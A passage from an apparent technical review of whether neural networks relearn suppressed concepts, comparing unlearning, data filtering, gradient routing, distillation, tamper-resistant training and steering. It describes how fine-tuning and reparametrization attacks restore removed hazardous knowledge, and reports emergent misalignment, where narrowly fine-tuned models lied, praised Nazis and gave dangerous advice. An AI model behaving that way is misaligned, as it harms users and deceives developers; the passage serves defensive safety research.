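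In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) retrained a model after trying to remove a concept from it. They first fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million parameters, to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responds to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its identified names that are correct and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it rose to 0.915.

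The concept had also moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and the layer two before it had the largest share, at 20 per cent. Lo and colleagues followed one neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs it responded to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and later to "Bronze" again as well. They suggest that neurons with a related role take over the lost concept, but warn that the relationship is loose.

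People who say that networks relearn removed concepts most often have this study in mind, but it proves less than its title suggests. The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model could simply have learned the task again. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, and the study had no control model that had never learned the task, so we can't tell whether the pruned model needed less training than a new one would have.

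The results for a second model, DistilGPT2, also cast doubt on whether the pruning hit the important neurons. Removing the top half of the ranking lowered its F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The study also measures a neuron's response by its rank within the model, so some layer will always have the largest share, however weakly the network represents the concept. The study does show that a small network that had lost half its neurons could perform the task again within a couple of epochs.

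*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for compensation in undamaged networks by comparing what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the layer before it. The cosine between their additions was typically about −0.2, whereas it would be positive or near zero if layers only built on each other's work. In the models whose training the study could follow, this pattern was absent at first and developed during pretraining. OLMo 7B, for example, didn't show it after 5 per cent of its training but did after 21 per cent.

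When Patrawala and colleagues made one layer's addition stronger or weaker, the next layer's reversal also changed with it. For some directions, the next layer removed one unit for each unit added, so cutting such a direction out of the earlier layer would change almost nothing downstream. The pirate direction that a developer finds at one layer may therefore never reach the output, and the concept may reach it by another route. However, Patrawala and colleagues didn't try to suppress a concept, and they didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

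Kim and Choi show that a model can express a concept in another way when one way is blocked. They told a model to love snails and asked it only for numbers. When they banned every digit, it wrote "Snail" over and over. When they banned that word, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill", "snoo" and "snip". They ran subtler versions of this test with 16 traits, six formats and two models. In 131 of the 192 combinations, the trait made the model overuse some character, and in 102 of those, banning that character brought out another. The bans barely changed the model's internal direction for the trait.

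As in the Hydra effect, all of that happened without training, so it shows how many outlets a concept has, not how gradient descent finds them. Kim and Choi also report a case in which the second premise fails. When they gave a model its favourite animal by fine-tuning instead of by instruction, the model stored the preference mostly as a push towards the first fragment of the animal's name, and banning that fragment closed the route. They conclude that the number of outlets depends on how the model holds the trait. A trait held as a concept, with a meaning and associations, affects many outputs, while a push towards a single token affects few.

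### How long relearning takes

The fourth premise is about time, and for very simple networks we can calculate the time exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks without any nonlinear steps, in which the layers just multiply their inputs by weights. Under suitable starting conditions, each relation in the data has its own pair of weights, *a* in the first layer and *b* in the second, and the network expresses the relation with strength *ab*. If the data support a strength of *s*, gradient descent with a small learning rate follows

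τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)  and  τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Each weight's speed depends on the size of the other, because a first-layer weight has no effect on the output if the second layer multiplies it by zero. If the two weights are equal, the product *u* = *ab* follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

(This *u* is the strength of a whole route with two layers.) Learning is slow at the start because *u* is small, and slow at the end because *s* − *u* is small. Integrating from a starting strength *u*₀ to a final strength *u*_f gives the time:

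*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[ *u*_f (*s* − *u*₀) / ( *u*₀ (*s* − *u*_f) ) ]

Suppose a network has learned the concept fully, with *s* = τ = 1, and a developer then suppresses it by shrinking the weights. The table shows how long the network takes to get back to a strength of 0.9.

| Weights after suppression | Strength of the concept | Time to relearn |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| Both 0.001 | 0.000001 | 8.0 |
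| One 0, the other still 1 | 0 | about 1.5 |
| Both exactly 0 | 0 | never, unless something disturbs them |

The relearning time depends only logarithmically on the size of the remnant, so making the remnant 10,000 times smaller multiplies the time by less than two and a half. Saxe and colleagues started their simulations at a strength of 0.000001, so a time of 8.0 can stand for learning from scratch. A network that keeps 1 per cent of the concept needs less than half that much training.

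The third row of the table is the biggest problem for judging suppression by behaviour. With one layer at zero, the concept's strength is exactly zero, lower than in either row above, yet the concept returns fastest. The formula doesn't apply because the weights are unequal, but Saxe and colleagues show that *a*² − *b*² stays constant during training, which makes this case solvable too. The intact layer passes the full signal back to the damaged one, which starts growing at once. An edit to one layer of a deep network could have the same weakness if the layers around it can still use the concept.

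If both weights are exactly zero, neither receives any gradient, so they stay there. This point is a saddle, where a small disturbance dies away if it gives the weights opposite signs but grows exponentially if it gives them the same sign. In a larger network, where other concepts share the same hidden units, random differences between batches of data can supply that disturbance. Setting the weights to zero therefore only delays relearning until something pushes them off the saddle.

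The strength of the relation in the data affects relearning time more than the size of the remnant does. If *s* falls to a tenth of its value, relearning from 0.000001 to nine-tenths of the new *s* takes about 69 units of time instead of 8.0. A developer can therefore delay relearning more by diluting the pirate text than by shrinking the pirate weights further.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a language model. As *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, a deep linear network can represent only linear relations between input and output, although its extra layers change how it learns. Such a network couldn't store a concept as a pattern that only a nonlinear step can read. The derivation also treats every relation separately, so training on one never restores another, whereas in Hinton and Plaut's experiments it did. Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a nonlinear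 network on one task and found similar learning curves, but they warn that the match probably depends on the task.

### Which premises a designer can deny

A designer can rarely make the second premise false, because a large network that has learned a concept with a meaning and many associations will nearly always have more than one way to express it. The fragment of an animal's name in Kim and Choi's fine-tuned models is an exception, which suggests that narrow behaviors learned late in training may be easier to block than concepts learned in pretraining.

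Denying the third premise means blocking every route, and nobody has a list of the routes in a large model. A designer could instead look for a point that many of them pass through. Kim and Choi found a small group of attention heads and neurons that put the trait into the output. Interfering with this group while the model wrote its lists only halved the preference that a student acquired, though interfering with the same number of random heads had no detectable effect. Blocking more will usually do more damage to the model's other abilities, since the weights that carry the pirate also carry other things.

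The fourth premise is easier to deny, because the block only has to outlast the planned training. In the two-route model with a slow second route, a developer who stops after 20 steps never sees the concept return. Methods that close more routes or slow them down are meant to cause this delay. But the designer has to know how fast the slowest-looking route is, which a short test can't measure.

Denying the first premise, unlike denying the others, removes the training pressure toward the concept. If new data or prompts mean that talking like a pirate no longer lowers the loss, it doesn't matter how many routes are open or how long training lasts. But it is hard to tell whether the reward is gone, because the data that made Qwen sycophantic showed no reward along the direction that Grant and colleagues measured.

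## Methods built to keep a concept out

Most of the methods described so far suppress a concept after the network has learned it, and they leave remnants that further training can restore. A developer can avoid remnants by planning the suppression before pretraining, but must then decide early what the network shouldn't know. A developer who starts from a finished network must either copy it into a new one or change it in ways that later training is slow to reverse.

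### Leaving the concept out of the data

If a network is never trained on pirate speech, its weights contain no knowledge of it to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried keeping out knowledge related to biological threats. They filtered the data in two stages, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

For the first stage, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the documents in the training data contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A classifier then judged the rest by their content. Because the word search handled most of the data, the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training did. A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded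 every document that the word search flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. These must have included a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers found no overall loss of ability on other subjects.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about facts that tend to accompany dangerous knowledge but aren't dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, so the team also used 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and a version that hides the options and compares the probability the model assigns to each answer. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

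O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. They did the same to models treated with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished network so that forget-set text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. The filtered models resisted relearning the subject better, and O'Brien and colleagues put their advantage over methods applied after pretraining at more than tenfold. When the models were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles instead, the filtered models' scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

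Rosati and colleagues got a very different result for the strongly filtered model. At the highest learning rate they used, its accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60 per cent after about 126 steps. At the next rate down, it was still at 48 per cent after 510 steps. The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues had stopped pretraining when the unfiltered model reached 50 per cent. A filtered model that scores 60 has overtaken the unfiltered one, so at least part of the rise must be new learning, either of biology or of how to answer this kind of question. Still, "resists 10,000 steps" describes one training setup, and developers shouldn't read it as a general property of the weights.

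A filtered network is close to the English-only oracle that Lee and colleagues used as a control, so filtering is the standard for other methods to match. But filtered models that lacked the biology facts could still use them when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it exposed them to the vocabulary of the questions.

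The main drawback of filtering is that it must happen before pretraining, so a developer who later wants to exclude another concept has to train the model again.

### Confining the concept to parts that can be deleted

A filter also has to find the text it is meant to remove. If it misses half of the pirate text, the network can learn to be a pirate from the other half. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed to let the network learn the concept, but in a place that the developer has chosen in advance and can later delete. Their procedure has three steps:

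1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons with random weights to some of the layers.
2. **Route.** Train the network from scratch on all the data. When it reaches text that carries a label for the concept, let every neuron take part in the prediction, but let the gradient change only the extra neurons in those layers.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

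The routing happens during backpropagation, which multiplies the gradient at each neuron by a number that the developer sets for that piece of text:

routed gradient = mask × ordinary gradient

On labelled text, the mask is 1 for the extra neurons and 0 for the original neurons in the same layers. Cloud and colleagues sometimes used a slightly negative value instead of 0, which pushes the original neurons away from the concept. On other text, the mask is 1 everywhere, so training is ordinary. The loss function doesn't change, so learning the concept still lowers the loss.

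The two-route model used earlier for gradient projection gives an idea of why this can work with incomplete labels. Let *u* be the strength of the concept in the extra neurons and *v* its strength in the original ones. Labelled pirate text strengthens only *u*, while unlabelled pirate text strengthens both equally. If a share *p* of the pirate text has labels, then *v* grows 1 − *p* times as fast as *u*. Both stop growing when they add up to 1, which leaves

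*v* = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

When half of the text is labelled, deleting the extra neurons leaves a third of the pirate concept. Filtering out the labelled half would leave all of it, because the unlabelled half is enough to bring *v* to 1. Once one route has reduced the error, the others have less to learn. This competition worked against projection, but it helps routing. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

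Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a model with 28 million parameters that they trained on children's stories. The concept to keep out covered any story that mentions forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the data. After deleting the extra neurons, they retrained the model on 64 of these stories and measured its loss on others. When only some of the stories had labels, routing kept this loss higher than filtering did, both before and after retraining. When all of them had labels, filtering was the most durable method, and routing did no better than RMU after adjusting for the damage routing did to the model's other abilities. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

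They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion wasn't selective. After 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original value, against 0.03 for web text. A rise of 0.18 means that the model gives the correct token about 17 per cent less probability on average, which is a modest effect after a very mild test. The rise hardly shrank when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had absorbed more than those words. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues continued this work in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) with a variant called selective gradient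 masking.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, also choose the concept's place in advance, but they do it by changing the loss. For each labelled example of the concept, they add a penalty

1 − *z* · *d*

where *z* is the example's activations, scaled to length one, and *d* is the direction that they have reserved for the concept. The penalty is zero when the activations lie exactly along that direction. A further penalty keeps different examples from crowding together.

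Fraser and Wielopolski used tiny autoencoders, which compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. The concept was red, and about 83 labelled examples out of 96,064 were enough to anchor it. Setting the weights for red's dimension to zero destroyed the network's ability to reproduce both red and its opposite, cyan, which the network had placed at the other end of the same axis. The researchers then added penalties that pushed every example off the axis, while the anchor pulled only red back. After this, deletion raised the error for red to 0.34, roughly what random colours would give, and left the other six colours in the test unharmed.

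These figures come from the most selective of 60 training runs, and deletion worked much more cleanly in some runs than in others. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether someone could recover the deleted concept. They warn that such a tidy arrangement might make recovery easier, because someone could use traces of the gap to infer what used to be there. It is also uncertain whether anchoring would work in a language model, where people may disagree about which passages contain the concept.

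### Copying the network's behaviour into a new one

Someone who already has a trained network, and can't start again with filtered data, can use distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as Gradient Difference. The result, called the teacher, no longer expresses the concept but probably still holds much of it. They then train another network, the student, to give the same probabilities for the next token. For each position in the text, the usual loss is

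sum over tokens of *p*(teacher) × ln[ *p*(teacher) / *p*(student) ]

which is zero when the two networks agree completely.

Distillation should leave the hidden remnants behind, because the student's loss depends only on the teacher's outputs. In the solvable networks of Saxe and colleagues, for example, relearning is fast when an intact layer sits next to a layer at zero. The intact layer has no effect on the outputs, so a student would not benefit from it. Consistent with this reasoning, the distilled clause networks of Kodama and colleagues never recovered the erased clause when trained on the other clauses.

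Distillation can only be as good as the unlearning that precedes it, because the student will also learn any trace of the concept that the teacher still expresses. That trace may be hard to notice, as when a student acquired a preference for owls from lists of numbers generated by another model. The developer also has to pay for a new training run in which both the teacher and the student process every token.

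O'Brien and colleagues describe Lee and colleagues' work as a proof of concept, since it used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of retraining. Both limits matter because a larger student might learn more from faint signals in the teacher's outputs, and O'Brien and colleagues retrained their own filtered models for 20 times as many steps.

### Training against simulated relearning

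In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues took a more direct approach, called tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR). They used two nested training loops to train a model so that fine-tuning it on the concept would fail.

The inner loop makes a temporary copy of the network and fine-tunes it on the forget set for a number of steps, as somebody trying to restore the concept would. The outer loop checks how much the copy has relearned. It then changes the original weights so that the next copy will relearn less, while a retain term protects the network's other abilities. If *θ* is the original weights and *A*(*θ*) is what they become after a simulated run *A*, the outer loop minimises

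retain loss(*θ*) + *c* × average over runs *A* of resistance loss(*A*(*θ*))

where the resistance loss is high if the copy has recovered the concept, and *c* sets the balance. Ordinary unlearning evaluates the concept only at *θ*, so it has no reason to prefer weights from which relearning is slow. TAR supplies that reason, but only for the runs that the inner loop simulates. These have to be fairly short, because each step of the outer loop requires a whole run of the inner one.

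Later evaluations of TAR were unfavourable. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate. They cite two earlier groups who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. They compared their filtered models with latent adversarial training instead, which they regard as algorithmically similar. Latent adversarial training simulates attacks that disturb a model's activations, whereas TAR simulates attacks that change its weights.

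Tests by Rosati and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that TAR's resistance depends heavily on the learning rate used in retraining. At the lowest of five rates, the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose only from 29 to 31 per cent in 510 steps, while an RMU model reached 56. At the four higher rates, the TAR model passed 60 per cent in roughly 66 to 126 steps. The original Llama model, which has had no unlearning and starts at 48 per cent, needed 10 to 30 steps. TAR therefore delayed relearning by less than a hundred steps at those rates. We would expect this pattern if the outer loop had learned to resist some kinds of training run and not others, although the measurements don't show that this is the cause.

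### Spreading the change across the representation

Another approach keeps ordinary unlearning but changes which directions it affects. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* starts from the principal components of a model's activations on the forget set. These are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and the first few account for most of the variation. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent changed the activations mainly along these dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change, but much less of the change along the minor components.

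The paper derives an approximate formula for this. If the activations have variance σ² along a component, the share of the change that *T* steps of retraining reverse is

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5 per cent along the second. The derivation treats the network as linear near its current weights. It also assumes that the retraining data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set, so different data might restore different components.

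The proposed remedy, minor-component unlearning, deletes the average activation and the top few components from the activations before it computes the unlearning loss, so training mostly changes the minor components. It can be combined with an earlier method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which deletes dominant components from the gradient. The table gives results on WMDP-Cyber, a set of questions related to cyberattacks. The base method, MLP Breaking, trains certain layers to produce outputs at right angles to their old ones. The researchers retrained each model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam.

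| Method | Accuracy before retraining (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | n/a | 65.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The result of combining all three is impressive, since guessing would score about 25 per cent. But targeting the minor components in the loss lowered the final accuracy by only about four points without CIR, and by less than one point when RMU was the base method. CIR accounted for most of the improvement. This fits the theory, because CIR also keeps the change away from the dominant components, but it means the way of avoiding them matters more than one would expect from the formula.

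Projecting the gradient did nothing against the evil persona because Grant and colleagues used it to block something that the training data kept reinforcing. It works in CIR because it is applied during unlearning, when the loss itself works against the concept and projection only determines where the change is made.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, spread the change by altering the optimiser. The usual choice, AdamW, adjusts each weight more or less independently. Spectral unlearning treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as one object and factors it as

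*G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

where *U* and *V* contain directions in the layer's output and input, and Σ contains the strength of the gradient along each pair. The method then discards Σ and changes the weights by a multiple of *UV*ᵀ. If the gradient has strengths 10 and 0.1 along two pairs, plain gradient descent moves the matrix 100 times as far along the first pair, while the spectral update moves it equally far along both. In practice, the team approximates this update with existing optimisers such as Muon and SOAP.

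The experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors. The overall score combines how little the model remembers, how well it protects privacy and how useful it remains. When the 3-billion-parameter model had to forget 5 per cent of the benchmark, the spectral version of Negative Preference Optimization scored 0.72, compared with 0.61 for AdamW and 0.74 for a model that had never trained on the forgotten data. But with 10 per cent to forget, the spectral version scored 0.73 and AdamW 0.72, and for RMU on the smaller model, one spectral version did worse than AdamW.

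Choi and colleagues report that the spectral updates also reduce recovery under relearning. This may be because changes along weak directions are harder to reverse, as the work on minor components suggests. But the model learns TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspected that such knowledge is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, studied a different kind of later training, in which a developer makes a model unlearn several subjects one after another. They used gradient ascent to make LLaMA2-7B unlearn biology, which lowered its accuracy on biology questions from 64.0 to 36.3 per cent. When they then made it unlearn chemistry and physics, its biology accuracy rose to 44.7 per cent. In most layers, the gradients for unlearning the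 different subjects pointed in partly opposite directions.

Their own method leaves the original weights alone and inserts a projection after some of the layers. To find what to delete, it collects activations from 200 examples of the unwanted subject and 200 of the material to keep. It removes from the unwanted activations everything that lies in the space of the wanted ones, and takes the two strongest directions in what is left. With these directions as the rows of a matrix *Q*, the projection replaces the activations *x* with

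*Px* = (*I* − *Q*ᵀ*Q*)*x*

Brief training then adjusts *Q* to raise the loss on the unwanted subject and keep it low on the rest. Each new subject adds two rows, and the earlier rows remain, so deleting chemistry doesn't bring back biology. On a scale where 1 means perfect forgetting with no drop in performance on the retained subjects, the method scored 0.905 after four subjects, and the best alternative scored 0.785. The method trained only about 100,000 parameters.

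Wu and colleagues also retrained their model for five epochs, after which its accuracy on the unlearned material was 38.3 per cent, compared with the 50.6 per cent they report for other methods. They attribute this to the projection being irreversible. No later layer can recover a component that *P* has deleted from the activations, but the network as a whole can still hold the deleted information, because the layers before the projection may still compute it, as they may with LEACE. The protection therefore depends on the projection staying in place and on the concept having no path that bypasses it.

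### Slowing convergence

Retraining is slow to reverse a change along a minor component because the loss is flat in that direction. Some researchers have tried to use this effect alone, by making the loss so unevenly curved that gradient descent can hardly move.

The simplest case is a quadratic loss with two weights,

½(λ₁*x*₁² + λ₂*x*₂²)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the distances from the best values and λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. With a learning rate η, each step multiplies *x*₁ by 1 − ηλ₁ and *x*₂ by 1 − ηλ₂. If η is larger than 2/λ₁, the first weight overshoots by more each time and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both.

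Suppose we choose η = 1/λ₁. The first weight reaches its best value in one step. The second keeps a share 1 − 1/κ of its error at each step, where κ = λ₁/λ₂ is the condition number. After *t* steps the remaining share is (1 − 1/κ)*ᵗ*, or about exp(−*t*/κ), so reducing the error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes about

*t* = κ ln(1/ε)

steps. To remove 99 per cent of the error, gradient descent needs about 460 steps when κ is 100 and about 46,000 when κ is 10,000. A designer who could place the pirate along *x*₂ and make λ₁ very large would seem to have a guarantee of durability.

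The guarantee holds only for plain gradient descent on these particular weights. If we write *x*₂ as √κ × *y* and train *y* instead, the second term of the loss becomes ½λ₁*y*². Both directions are now equally steep, so one step is enough. This changes only the parametrization (the choice of numbers that training adjusts), not what the network computes. A different optimiser can also reduce the number of steps. With momentum it falls to roughly √κ ln(1/ε), which is 460 for κ = 10,000, and Newton's method, which divides each step by the curvature, needs only one.

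Rosati and colleagues worked out how much of this applies to real networks. Their bounds use the largest curvature *L* instead of κ, because a language model's loss isn't quadratic. For a convex loss, the best method that uses only gradients has a guarantee of coming within ε of the minimum after about

√(2*LD*²/ε)

steps, where *D* is the distance from the starting weights to the solution. A designer could try to increase *D*, but fine-tuning usually finds a solution close to the pretrained weights. One could also try to trap training in a bad local minimum, but these are rare in deep networks and hard to find. That leaves *L*.

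The SpecDef method raises *L* without changing what the network computes. For example, if two weights in successive layers are both 1, their product is 1 and the loss has ordinary curvature in each. If one is 10,000 and the other 0.0001, the product is still 1, but a tiny change to the small weight has 10,000 times the effect, and the curvature in that direction is 100 million times larger. SpecDef similarly rescales the strongest directions of a few weight matrices and adds layers that compensate. Scores on general benchmarks changed by about one point at most.

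With a multiplier of 10,000, retraining an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP-Bio failed at all five learning rates. Within about 10 to 13 steps, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled, which was the team's threshold for breakdown. The same multiplier also prevented retraining of a 20-billion-parameter model, but that model could still learn with a multiplier of 1,000. Too small a multiplier can even speed up learning, because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable.

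Since such a bound depends on the optimiser, Rosati and colleagues also tried three that partly account for curvature: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon performed best, reaching 62 per cent at one learning rate with a multiplier of 1,000, but it broke down in every run at 100,000. These optimisers only approximate the curvature, so they are far less effective than Newton's method is on a quadratic.

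The dependence on parametrization is the more serious problem. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who understands the protection can restore fast training, with computational overhead that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. When they tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest protection they tried raised memory use about sixfold and the time per step nearly threefold. Under their assumptions, the proof covers every method that slows training by raising curvature while leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. They conclude that convergence control can prevent accidents but can't provide security against a capable attacker.

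SpecDef also fails to do what the developer of the pirate model wanted, because it stops the network from learning more maths as well as from relearning the pirate concept. A single very steep direction forces a tiny learning rate for the whole network, which blocks fine-tuning on every subject. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later work might tie the steep directions to particular kinds of data, but this would bring back the problem of finding every direction a concept can use.

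### How the results compare

The table lists the largest models and longest retraining for which the sources give a clear result.

| Method | Model | Retraining | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Held out better than circuit breaking | New pretraining; no overall loss found on other subjects |
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | 20 steps on two documents | Loss still 0.18 higher on virology text | Loss 0.03 higher on web text |
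| Sparse concept anchoring | Autoencoder with a five-number code | Recovery left open | Error for red rose to 0.34 | None on six other colours in the chosen run |
| Distillation after unlearning | Up to 500 million | Up to 500 steps | More durable than the unlearning alone | Training a new network |
| TAR | 8 billion | Up to 510 steps | Passed 60% in about 66 to 126 steps at four of five learning rates | Less fluent text; worse at unrelated tasks |
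| Minor components with CIR | 8 billion | Four-fifths of the facts | Accuracy on the rest rose from 25.9% to 31.6% | MMLU fell from 65.1% to 64.7% |
| Spectral unlearning | 3 billion | Less recovery reported | Overall score 0.72, against 0.74 without the data | Usefulness 0.65, against 0.68 without the data |
| Metamorphosis representation projection | 7 billion | Five epochs | Accuracy 38.3%, against 50.6% for other methods | About 100,000 trained parameters; projection must stay in place |
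| SpecDef | 8 and 20 billion | About 10 steps before breakdown | No relearning at a high enough multiplier | Blocks all fine-tuning |

Few of these figures can be compared. The 10,000 steps for data filtering are the length of the test, whereas the 66 to 126 steps for TAR are the number needed to reach a threshold. SpecDef's 10 steps are the number before the model broke, so in that case a smaller number means a stronger defence. The two accuracies after retraining, 31.6 and 38.3 per cent, come from different questions with different numbers of options, so guessing would give different scores. Gradient routing's result is a loss, which has no fixed relation to accuracy.

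Rosati and colleagues made the best comparison, using a single test for all the models. At the second-highest learning rate, the original Llama 3.1 8B scored above 60 per cent on WMDP-Bio after 20 training steps. The same model took 30 steps after RMU, 40 after Negative Preference Optimization and 66 after TAR. The filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues had still not passed 60 per cent after 510 steps. That model was smaller, had less training and started from a lower score than the original Llama, so some of the gap would probably remain without the filter.

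## Changing what the data teach instead of blocking it

Data filtering prevented relearning longest in those comparisons. It works by removing the text that rewards learning the concept, but a developer who wants better maths needs the sums in the pirate text. Other methods keep the text and supply the concept from outside the weights during training, so the network can predict pirate speech without learning it.

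Like filtering, these methods are forms of reshaping, which means changing the training setup so that learning the concept no longer lowers the loss. Blocking prevents some of the ways the network could learn the concept, but learning it would still lower the loss.

### What happens when something else supplies the concept

The two-route model needs only one more term to show how this works. As before, *u* and *v* are the strengths of the two routes, and the network fully expresses the concept when they add up to 1. Suppose that something outside the weights adds an amount *c* of the concept during training. The loss becomes

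½(1 − *u* − *v* − *c*)²

Both routes change in proportion to the error, 1 − *u* − *v* − *c*, so learning stops when *u* + *v* = 1 − *c*. The developer removes *c* at deployment, which leaves only what the network has learned.

| Supplied during training (*c*) | Strength at the end of training | Strength at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

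When *c* is 1, the error is zero from the start, so the gradient is zero along every route, including routes nobody has found. Gradient projection, by contrast, blocks *u* but lets *v* grow to 1. When *c* is 1.2, the network learns to subtract the excess and ends up less like a pirate than before training. The second column is the same in every row, so a developer can't judge the method from what the network does during training.

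This calculation assumes that whatever the network learns with the supply in place will stay the same without it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, drop that assumption. They supply the trait through an instruction in the prompt, and their approximate formula is

change in the trait at deployment = *k* × (level the data reward − level the instruction already elicits)

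where *k* is the share of the learned change that remains when the instruction is gone. If the data reward a level of 1, the instruction elicits 0.7 and *k* is 0.5, the trait rises by 0.15 instead of 0.3. A low *k* is a mixed blessing, because it can also cut what the model keeps of the maths.

Wichers and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini, using training answers that combined a wanted trait and an unwanted one. Across eight traits, *k* was close to 1. When the answers were playful and brief, an instruction to be brief stopped the model from learning almost any of the brevity but hardly affected how much playfulness it learned. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy. The researchers suggest that playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway, so the instruction had produced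 both traits.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the testing has used emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad examples of one narrow task makes it act against its developers' intentions in other situations too. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

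Researchers usually test for the effect by asking the model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and having another language model grade 100 answers to each. The training examples needn't look evil. In *Inoculation Prompting* (a separate paper with the same main title), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

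In these experiments, the insecure code corresponds to the maths and the bad character to the pirate. A good method should let the model learn to write insecure code without picking up the bad character. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites Soligo and colleagues' explanation that the model learns both because becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject only, and is a more stable solution.

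### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, the procedure for an "evil" trait has four steps:

1. **Collect answers.** Ask the model the same questions under a prompt that tells it to be evil and under one that tells it to be helpful. Keep the answers that a judge model confirms as evil or good.
2. **Find the direction.** At one layer, take the difference *e* between the average activations for the two sets, much as Grant and colleagues did for their "evil" persona.
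3. **Add it during training.** While fine-tuning on the new data, replace the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + α*e*, where α sets the strength.
4. **Remove it.** Deploy the model without the added vector.

The added vector corresponds to *c*. Adding a constant does not block the gradient through the layer, so the model can still learn other things from the same examples.

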